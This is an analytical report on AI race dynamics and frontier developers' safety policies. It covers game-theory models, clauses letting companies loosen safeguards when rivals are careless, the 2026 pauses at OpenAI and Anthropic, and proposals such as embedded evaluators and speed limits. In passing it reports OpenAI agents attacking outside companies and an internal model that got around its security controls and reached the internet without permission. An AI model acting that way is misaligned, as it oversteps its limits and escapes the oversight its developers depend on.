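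Promises can also help when someone enforces them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds them to the imitation model. Two teams can agree to play Safe, and a team that breaks the agreement loses speed as a punishment. If the other team does the punishing, it slows down too. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most successful strategy is to keep promises to teams that also make them, punish cheats, and play Unsafe against anyone who refuses to promise. If punishment slows the punisher too much or the cheat too little, some teams promise safety and then cheat.

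In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, players represent governments and AI companies, can negotiate, and all face the consequences if advanced AI goes wrong. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between 2020 and 2024. In these games, companies generally ended up racing, and they often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Cooperation usually required a government to step in. Players often broke agreements they had made hurriedly near the end of a game.

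These games are weaker evidence than an experiment because the findings rest on the recollections of three facilitators, who had written records of only 17 of the games. The designers also built the game so that companies would race unless governments acted early, which makes the frequent races unsurprising. How players used the chance to negotiate is more informative. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the best prospects came from recognizing the danger early, building trust over several years of game time, and agreeing on strict verification, though even then a dice roll usually decided whether the AI was safe.

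## What company safety policies say about rivals

Players in a laboratory race have to guess how a rival will respond if they cut corners, but frontier developers have publicly said, in part, how they would respond. Since 2023, most have published safety policies that list dangerous capabilities to test for and the safeguards a model with those capabilities needs. In several, the company also explains when it might loosen its own requirements because of a competitor's actions.

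### An exception for emergencies

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build more capable models before it could meet the safeguards for the next level.

The policy contained an exception for extreme emergencies, in which Anthropic could "envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it. AI also had to be useful for stopping it. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

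This clause comes closer to the overtaking argument than any other described here. The exception applies only if the danger is near, the rival is far worse than Anthropic, and Anthropic's AI helps prevent the catastrophe (the quantity k in the earlier formula). A commercial competitor that tests its models a little less thoroughly would not qualify. The exception does not require Anthropic to show that it has no safer option, although a government might well ask it to.

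In the same document, Anthropic rejected a weaker excuse for reducing safeguards, that other companies' models were already dangerous. It measured how much danger a model added to a world with search engines and textbooks but without other advanced AI. A model might later need fewer safeguards if society's defenses improved, but not because of a competitor's language model, since Anthropic wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". If other models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

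### From stopping a rival to adding little

By May 2025 Anthropic had partly given up that position. Under a footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The stated reason is that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

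This test is much easier to meet than the 2023 one because it does not require the competitor to be a rogue state, the catastrophe to be imminent, or Anthropic to consult a government first.

The footnote's reasoning also differs, because it doesn't assume that looser safeguards would help Anthropic stop its competitor. Under the earlier arithmetic, a developer that cannot stop its rival can only raise the total risk by dropping safeguards. The footnote's argument allows for that increase but depends on it being small. A developer that wants the lowest total risk would still need another reason to accept the increase, such as protecting safety research or political influence that it could lose by falling behind.

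The marginal-risk argument for loosening safeguards when a competitor lacks them is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If a competitor releases a model that will help anyone make a biological weapon, Anthropic prevents little by refusing the same requests, because people can already get that help elsewhere. But a competitor's failure to control its AI does nothing to make Anthropic's AI safer. If the competitor's AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and Anthropic's has an independent 2% chance, the total risk is 11.8%. If Anthropic loosens its safeguards until its own risk is also 10%, the total rises to 19%.

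Even genuinely small contributions to risk can add up. If five companies each run an independent 5% risk, the total is about 23%. Each could truthfully say that its own exit from the industry would lower the total by only about four percentage points.

### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, was still current on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026).

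Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for.

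For some dangers, Anthropic's plans nearly match its recommendations. For example, it expects to meet its own recommendation for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends for developers and what it plans for itself is wide for AI that can automate AI research. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even the best-resourced states could not steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. That probably means about level 4 on the five-level security scale mentioned earlier, which is higher than experts generally rate AI companies. Anthropic also recommends that the developer be able to stop its own chief executive from getting around the rules. For itself, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work with AI searching them for threats,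 systematic tests of its models' behavior, and published reports with outside review. These plans apply even if a competitor is careless, but Anthropic can complete them all without showing that its AI is safe enough to continue.

Competitors also affect how much security a developer needs. Anthropic recommends protection against the strongest likely attackers who are not part of a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not have to defend their models against each other, so an agreement could make safeguards cheaper as well as more common.

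### Three promises and a gap

An appendix to the 2026 policy makes some of Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors. The promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic crosses that threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI and automation is a plausible main cause.

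| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant |
| All close competitors have strong safety measures | To delay until its own protection at least matches theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
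| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row does not appear in the appendix. It covers the situation where Anthropic has neither a clear lead nor careful competitors, which is when people make the overtaking argument. One careless company is enough to create this situation, because the promise to match careful competitors applies only if every developer that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case for its safety.

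Uncertainty has the same effect. Anthropic must have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, or strong evidence that all close competitors are careful. It admits that it often won't know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgment. Such uncertainty is likely to be common because companies keep their strongest models private for a time.

The gap does not commit Anthropic to racing, and the company writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix does not cover. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But competitors cannot rely on such a pause, because Anthropic is free to end it or never begin it.

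These promises may already matter. In an amended share prospectus filed on November 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company bases its decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though the company was uncertain about this. The appendix covers highly capable models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the company may have to decide which row of the table applies before it has built such a model.

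Outsiders can check only part of that decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July, but agrees that the catastrophic risks from its models were low at that time. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. METR could not publish some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models, because Anthropic redacted information that it said could speed up other developers. The race therefore makes it harder for competitors to see the evidence on which their promises to each other depend.

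### Who approves a marginal-risk argument

The 2026 policy keeps marginal-risk reasoning but adds a procedure for using it. The procedure applies if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because other companies' systems would pose much of that risk anyway.

In its Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months, Anthropic must then compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors. It must also explain how that comparison affected its assessment, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

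Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report. They then inform the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that monitors the company's safety work. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Anthropic does not define "major role," which gives the two officers some room to avoid this requirement. The Board can also change the policy itself after consulting the Trust, without needing its agreement.

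When Anthropic decides whether a model could help a skilled team create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, it compares the model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. Competitors' newer models therefore don't affect this judgment. They can matter only later, when Anthropic decides whether to proceed despite the danger.

Anthropic defines marginal-risk analysis as taking account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A model that anyone can already download poses a risk that a company can reasonably treat as unavoidable. The risk from a competitor's next model may be avoidable, because the competitor may look at what Anthropic does before deciding how careful to be. If each company treats the risk from the other's future models as fixed, both can justify taking risks that they could have avoided together.

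### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to help a careful competitor. In April 2025, the company addressed careless competitors in a new version of its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. The policy covers AI that could help with biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or improve AI itself. It classes a capability as "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create new ones.

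If another developer releases a system with such capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It set itself four conditions, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also lists:

- It must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed.
- It must judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
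- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Anthropic's 2025 footnote had no equivalent of the last condition, which prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of a careless competitor's. But if the competitor has no safeguards, almost any safeguard is more protective and would meet this condition. The main limit is then the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself decides what counts as a meaningful increase in that risk.

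OpenAI had few safeguards to adjust for the most dangerous models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary of the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had to do so in 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

Competition can also weaken safety work without anyone invoking a clause. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a news story from the time of the new framework, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had given testers less than a week to check a major model. Sources also told the newspaper that OpenAI ran many safety tests on earlier versions of models than the ones it released. OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety.

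OpenAI may not keep the clause on competitors. In August 2026 it was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The immediate cause was the behavior of its own models, not a competitor's. On September 1 the company still linked to the April 2025 version. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its safeguards in research, internal use and public release, but it is still unclear whether OpenAI will keep the four conditions.

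### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Three other developers published policies in 2025 that refer to competitors less directly: Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework.

| Company | Relevant rule in 2025 | What a careless competitor could change |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Some safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry, and the company's own use of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | Google DeepMind might not adopt them |
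| Meta | The strictest category is for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack | If a competitor's model enabled the same attack, Meta's would no longer be unique |
| xAI | The company may release a model despite a bad score on a risk test if it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks | xAI might see less added risk in a release |

Google DeepMind's position resembles the one Anthropic adopted a year later. Meta needs no escape clause because its definition of danger already compares its models with what is available elsewhere. A company that counts only the risk unique to its own model can become less strict when a competitor releases a dangerous one, without announcing a policy change.

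### What a conditional promise can achieve

A promise that depends on a competitor's behavior can make restraint worthwhile for both companies. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, A promises to do whatever B does, and B believes it. B can then no longer expect to get 4 by racing alone or 0 by showing restraint alone. It gets 3 if it shows restraint and 2 if it races, so restraint is its best choice.

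Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors gives a company that invests in strong safeguards some assurance that Anthropic will not use the resulting delay to pull ahead.

However, A has to want to keep its promise. Once B has shown restraint, A could get 4 by racing and only 3 by keeping its promise. A company interested only in profit would need another reason to keep its word, such as employees who would leave or customers who would object if it raced. In a stag hunt the promise is easier to believe, because racing against a restrained rival would give A only 2.

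Having several competitors makes the promise less useful. Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors, and each is 90% likely to have strong safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that all four do is only 66%. A company could therefore do everything Anthropic asks and get no promise of delay in return, because of another competitor that neither of them controls. Anthropic could promise to match each careful company separately, but a careless one might then overtake them both while Anthropic delayed.

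Anthropic's promise to wait when it has a clear lead is limited because waiting uses up the lead. If Anthropic were six months ahead and considered a lead of less than two months insignificant, it could wait about four months. Once a competitor caught up, the promise would no longer apply, even if neither company's AI was safe. Still, it makes sense to ask the most of a leader, because it has the least to gain by dropping safeguards.

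An exception for careless rivals may lead competitors who read it to cut safety further. In the single-round race described earlier, a leader's public commitment to complete safety greatly lowered the risk, because the second team then needed to cut its own safety only slightly to win. If the leader reserves the right to respond, the second team may expect it to cut safety too, and cut its own further in advance.

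But the leader in that example lost the race by keeping its promise. Few companies would do that, and competitors may not believe a company that says it would. A promise with a limited exception can be more credible than an absolute one, especially if the company cannot use the exception quickly or quietly. Requiring the company to consult a government, confirm the facts, announce the change and get approval from people who do not gain from speed helps make the exception credible.

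### How standards can fall step by step

Suppose two companies each test every new model for 20 weeks before release. Each has a policy of testing for two weeks longer than its competitor, which resembles OpenAI's condition of staying more protective than its rivals. But each company does half of its testing in private, where the other can't see it.

1. A sees 10 weeks of testing at B and cuts its own from 20 weeks to 12.
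2. B sees 6 of A's 12 weeks and cuts its own from 20 weeks to 8.
3. A sees 4 of B's 8 weeks and cuts its own again, from 12 weeks to 6.

Suppose also that each company's AI starts with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, that this chance doubles for every four weeks of testing the company skips, and that the two risks are independent.

| | A's testing | B's testing | Risk from A | Risk from B | Total risk |
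|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 weeks | 20 weeks | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| After step 1 | 12 weeks | 20 weeks | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| After step 2 | 12 weeks | 8 weeks | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| After step 3 | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | 11% | 8% | 18% |

Neither company has broken its policy as it understands it. At every step, the company cutting its testing time believes it still tests for longer than its competitor. If they continued, each would approach four weeks of testing, and the total risk would approach about 29%.

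Hidden testing causes this, not the policy itself. If each company could see everything the other did, A would see B test for 20 weeks and would test for 22, and B would then test for 24. The same rule would raise standards until longer testing became too burdensome. Amodei hopes the Race to the Top will have this effect, which depends on companies being able to show competitors how careful they are. Anthropic likewise writes in its appendix that such commitments may help if developers invest in "legible demonstrations" that they prioritize safety.

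A limit on added risk would not necessarily stop safeguards from falling. Each step in the example raises total risk by less than seven percentage points, but together the steps raise it by 16. A company that checks only whether its next change adds little risk will keep finding that it does, because it counts the risk from its competitor's last change as existing risk.

A fixed baseline avoids this. If A had to compare its AI with a world that had no other advanced AI, as Anthropic did in 2023, B's testing would be irrelevant and A would have no reason to make the first cut. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the 2025 policy, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that "Reality does not grade on a curve". An AI that is 11% likely to cause a catastrophe is just as dangerous when a competitor's AI seems worse.

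A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because it requires a company to keep an expensive safeguard after a competitor has made it nearly useless, for example by releasing a model that provides the same dangerous information. This is the strongest argument for marginal-risk clauses, and it supports a narrow exception for the safeguard that no longer works.

### The dispute over Anthropic's rewrite

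Critics of the 2026 rewrite can quote Anthropic's own words. In 2023 the company committed to pause if it could not meet its safety standards. In 2025 it described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause. Anyone who joined Anthropic, or trusted it more, because of that commitment has some reason to feel misled.

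*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the policy's rewriting, anticipates that people will be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". It argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did so that he could not give in to the Sirens.

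The earlier documents only partly support this defense. The 2025 footnote did give such a warning publicly, nine months before the rewrite. The exception in the 2023 policy was much narrower. It concerned a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and elsewhere in the policy Anthropic refused to let competitors' models lower its standards. Anthropic's summary in the 2026 policy also fits poorly with the defense, because it describes the previous policy as a commitment to acceptable absolute risk "without regard to" whether other developers did the same.

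The timing also supports the critics' case. The 2025 footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had crossed, or was about to cross, a threshold without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause while acknowledging that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

Supporters can answer that this was the honest time to drop the promise. If Anthropic already expected to break it under pressure, leaving it in the policy would have misled competitors and governments that were relying on it. A company that waits until a promise becomes hard to keep also has to rewrite its policy when its judgment is least trustworthy. The new policy adds measures such as regular public reports on overall risk and goals for safety work that Anthropic will publicly grade itself against.

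Those additions help outsiders see what Anthropic is doing, but they do not commit it to stop. Whether the exchange lowers total risk depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep its old promise when facing a careless competitor. Little was lost if Anthropic was almost certain to break the promise, but the promise was worth something if there was even a moderate chance Anthropic would keep it, partly because breaking it would have been embarrassing.

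The effects may also reach beyond one company, because policies like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI. A law that requires each company to follow its own published policy would hold Anthropic only to the weaker promise. If the law instead set the same minimum for every developer, most of these clauses would be unnecessary, at least among the companies it covers.

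## Slowing down alone, and arrangements that would make it last

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed part of their work, although no law or agreement required their rivals to do the same. Both companies also proposed rules that would bind everyone, because a company that slows down alone bears the whole burden and can't know whether anyone will follow.

### OpenAI's two pauses

On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Its Preparedness Framework had committed it to pause development at that point, according to Fortune (2026). The company was also still dealing with the breach in which its agents had attacked outside companies. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned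 to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

Fortune calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any of its development over safety, but some work on Astra continued under stricter security. The rest had to wait until OpenAI could move it to safer systems, starting with safety research.

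OpenAI wrote that the new security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for the delays. It estimated that monitoring its models for dangerous behavior takes about 20% as much computing power as running them. If 100 processors are running a model, about 20 more have to monitor it, and a rival that skipped the monitoring could use those 20 for research.

A second pause followed in September, after an internal model got around its security controls and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Both pauses came after OpenAI had seen signs of danger in its own systems, so they are weaker evidence that a company would slow down for a danger it only expected.

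### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's delay is closer to that case. On November 30, Amodei announced that the first stage of training for the company's next model would begin in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and make its behavior more reliable, and it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

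IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also limited internal use of one model while it finished testing. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that more than 100 employees moved to safety and security work, joining dozens who had moved earlier. The company found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, though the total doesn't show how many were serious.

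For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, researchers may not use it to make later models more capable, but they may use it for safety research if Anthropic considers it safe enough for internal use.

It is hard to say how much the delay hurts Anthropic. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the American companies are usually only a few months apart, and Chinese models are seldom more than six to twelve months behind them. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. But Lifland, as mentioned earlier, forecast that such a delay would set progress back by only two or three days, because other research goes on. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, but that doesn't settle the question, because technology stocks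 were recovering in general and Anthropic had just joined some major share indexes.

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, several times longer than the one Anthropic adopted. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) describes this gap as a sign of pressure from investors. The models of races would also predict it, because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals each day, while a common rule makes them wait too.

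### Whether rivals followed

OpenAI paused in August, Amodei called for pacing in September, and Anthropic delayed its model in November. Amodei said he was calling for pacing because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had behaved so badly in the breach. So although the sequence looks like restraint spreading from one company to another, Anthropic may have been responding more to OpenAI's accident than to its pause.

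Neither Google DeepMind nor any Chinese developer is known to have made a comparable pause. Companies can slow down without announcing it, and a slower pace would take months to show in released models, so it is too early to conclude that these developers ignored the example.

*Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, August 6, 2026) reported that Google was concentrating its AI leadership in California to develop its Gemini models faster, and that it planned to spend as much as $205 billion in 2026. Hassabis, who had said in January that he would support a pause if every competitor joined, became strategic chairman. Google made these changes before OpenAI announced its pause, so they were not a response to it, but they show the kind of competition a company faces if it slows down alone.

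### How one company's restraint could help

A leader that slows down can spend part of its lead on safety. Whether this lowers the total risk depends on how much safer the delay makes its AI and how likely it becomes that someone else will finish first. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a delay cuts the risk from the leader's AI from 25% to 15%, and that the danger ends if the first developer to finish does so safely.

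| | No delay | Delay that costs little of the lead | Delay that costs most of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance of finishing first | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Risk from the leader's AI if first | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| **Total risk if the rival's AI is 30% dangerous** | **26.5%** | **21%** | **25.5%** |
| **Total risk if the rival's AI is 50% dangerous** | **32.5%** | **29%** | **39.5%** |

If the delay uses up little of the lead, it lowers the total risk unless the rival's AI is more than 85% likely to cause a catastrophe. If it uses up most of the lead, it raises the total risk once that probability exceeds 32.5%. The common objection that rivals will take the company's place is therefore strong against a long pause by a company with a narrow lead, but weak against a short delay. Anthropic made this objection in February, when it gave up its general promise to pause.

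Slowing down can also persuade a rival to pace, which matters most in the middle range of danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But it is convincing only if a company that meant to race would not do the same. A delay that sets a company back two or three days is weak evidence, because almost any company could accept it. Letting outsiders inspect unreleased models is more convincing, because a company that was secretly racing would have something to hide.

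Rivals can also copy a practice without caring about the reason for it. Amodei's Race to the Top depends on this, and he concedes in a footnote that it still works, though less well, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues from this concession that a company has less need to be first if it can set an example from second place, and that by trying to be first it pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster. Mowshowitz also thinks that even the best current practices are far from good enough, in which case companies that copy them are still not safe. Amodei can answer that a company in front has more influence on the others, but he gives no measure of how much influence it would lose by falling back.

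### What companies need from each other

Companies that want to slow down together have to agree on a pace, be able to see whether the others are keeping to it, and stand to lose more than they would gain by breaking it. They also need to know that nobody outside the arrangement will overtake them. Each proposal discussed in 2026 would provide some of these conditions.

| Arrangement | What it would provide | Position in early December 2026 |
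|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | A view of hidden progress | Anthropic has begun working with them |
| Speed limits in law | A common pace and a penalty for breaking it | Proposed |
| White House Accord | Common safety controls and audits | Voluntary, with six signatories |
| Antitrust exemption | Freedom to negotiate a pace | Would need government support |
| Agreement with China | Assurance about foreign rivals | Early talks |
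| Threats of sabotage | A reason not to race even without trust | Proposed in 2025 |

Windfall clauses and changes to the price of computing power, both covered earlier, work differently because they change what a company gains from winning or what it pays for speed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The first of the three steps in Amodei's September essay is for every frontier developer to host embedded evaluators, who are independent experts with nearly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and in October it agreed to an assessment by METR.

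METR's researchers used internal data and staff interviews to estimate that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier. A competitor could not have learned this by testing released models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, cooperation can fail if a company can race in secret for long enough, and evaluators could shorten that time.

Outside evaluators can help a slowdown last only if their findings reach the other companies, and Anthropic has already kept some of METR's evidence private to avoid helping competitors. Evaluators could get around this by announcing only whether a company had kept to an agreed limit. For example, no outsider can tell from Anthropic's products whether it is observing its 14-day wait, but an evaluator with access to its systems could check and report yes or no.

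The arrangement is also one-sided at present, since competitors can learn something about Anthropic from METR without Anthropic learning the same about them. A bank's supervisors have legal powers and report to the government, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. A company could withdraw the invitation when it had most to hide, although doing so would itself be a warning.

### A speed limit in law

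Amodei's second essay proposes a law with five parts:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models and audit the companies.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human control.
- Regulators could block the training or release of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

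The rules would cover models that companies use only internally. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's June proposals, had asked for less. It called for regular published risk reports and independent evaluation, which would inform the public, but Amodei now also wants regulators to be able to stop a company.

The speed limit would make the 60-to-90-day wait mandatory, and a regulator could extend it. A fixed wait hardly matters while each model takes a long time to build, but it matters more as development speeds up. The next table shows how many generations of models a company could build in a year if it needed each one to build the next:

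| Time to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19.2 | 3.8 |

A 90-day wait allows only about four generations a year, however fast the AI becomes at building its successor. A 14-day wait allows up to 26 generations, so it would do much less to restrain an intelligence explosion, but it would still give researchers two weeks to notice problems with a model before they relied on it.

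A company could try to get around the limit by continuing to work with its previous model during the wait, making each generation a bigger jump, or improving one model through many small updates and arguing that none of them was a new model. Amodei's last principle helps, because a regulator that can block a dangerous level of capability doesn't have to decide how many models it took to reach that level.

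A law can also change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, racing alone was worth 1 more than joint restraint, and racing against a racer was worth 2 more than holding back. If violators are sure to be penalized, a penalty between 1 and 2 turns the game into a stag hunt, and a penalty above 2 makes restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. If regulators catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to be above 4, which is a company's total payoff from racing alone. If they catch 90%, a penalty just over 2.2 is enough. Evaluators who help regulators catch more violations therefore allow a speed limit to work with smaller penalties.

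Even a very large fine may be too small to deter a company that expects to make trillions of dollars, and lawsuits after the harm has happened have the same weakness. The power to block a model works better because it removes the expected gain. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep existing liability for harm but don't think it is enough. They also agree that American states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress does.

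### OpenAI's limits on capability

Hours after Amodei published his essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents limits on superintelligence as part of keeping people in control. Companies would agree on how capable AI may become relative to people. They could raise the limit as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

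OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published the company's own scores.

A shared measure would help companies avoid the disputes over the safety threshold described earlier. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and changes smoothly as models improve, but it is a poor guide to some of the most worrying abilities. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks, including cyberattacks, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Scores also depend on the text used, so all the companies would have to test their models on the same secret text.

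As Constantin points out, OpenAI does not say where its proposal would set the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company broke it. OpenAI says only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair if the companies themselves decide when the limit may rise, but too harsh if someone independent decides.

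Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks Altman for worrying about a danger he could reduce. OpenAI answers that without shared rules, careful companies fall behind. Its pauses make that answer somewhat more credible, since slowing down had already hurt the company. Pachocki likewise argues that companies cannot deal with the risks alone and need common standards and help from governments, according to Outlook Business.

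### The White House Accord

Six companies have already accepted some common commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed in September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Amodei writes that the accord also recommends steps similar to embedded evaluation.

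The accord helps mainly by having the companies act at the same time, so a company that hires auditors and builds up its safety team doesn't have to wonder whether it is the only one paying for them. The audits could also reveal whether a competitor was cutting safeguards, if the auditors published enough of what they found.

But the accord doesn't set a pace, and Gan's model suggests that audits without a speed limit leave the race about as fast as before. The accord is also voluntary and doesn't include Chinese developers. Companies will hire their own auditors, who may hesitate to anger a client. Accounting firms have long faced the same conflict of interest, and governments responded by regulating the auditors as well as the companies.

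### Permission to negotiate

Two competitors that agreed to delay their next models might be breaking US antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products could look like one. Good intentions are not a sufficient defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Court held that competitors could not justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

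The law allows each company to watch its rivals and decide for itself to slow down. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model cooperate this way, and it may explain why Anthropic and OpenAI have made their proposals in public essays. But companies that cannot negotiate will find it hard to settle on a threshold, compare evidence of danger, or clear up a suspicion before it starts a race. Amodei says some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

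An antitrust exemption would let frontier AI developers discuss slowing down together. That might be enough in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company could agree to a slower pace and then gain by breaking the agreement.

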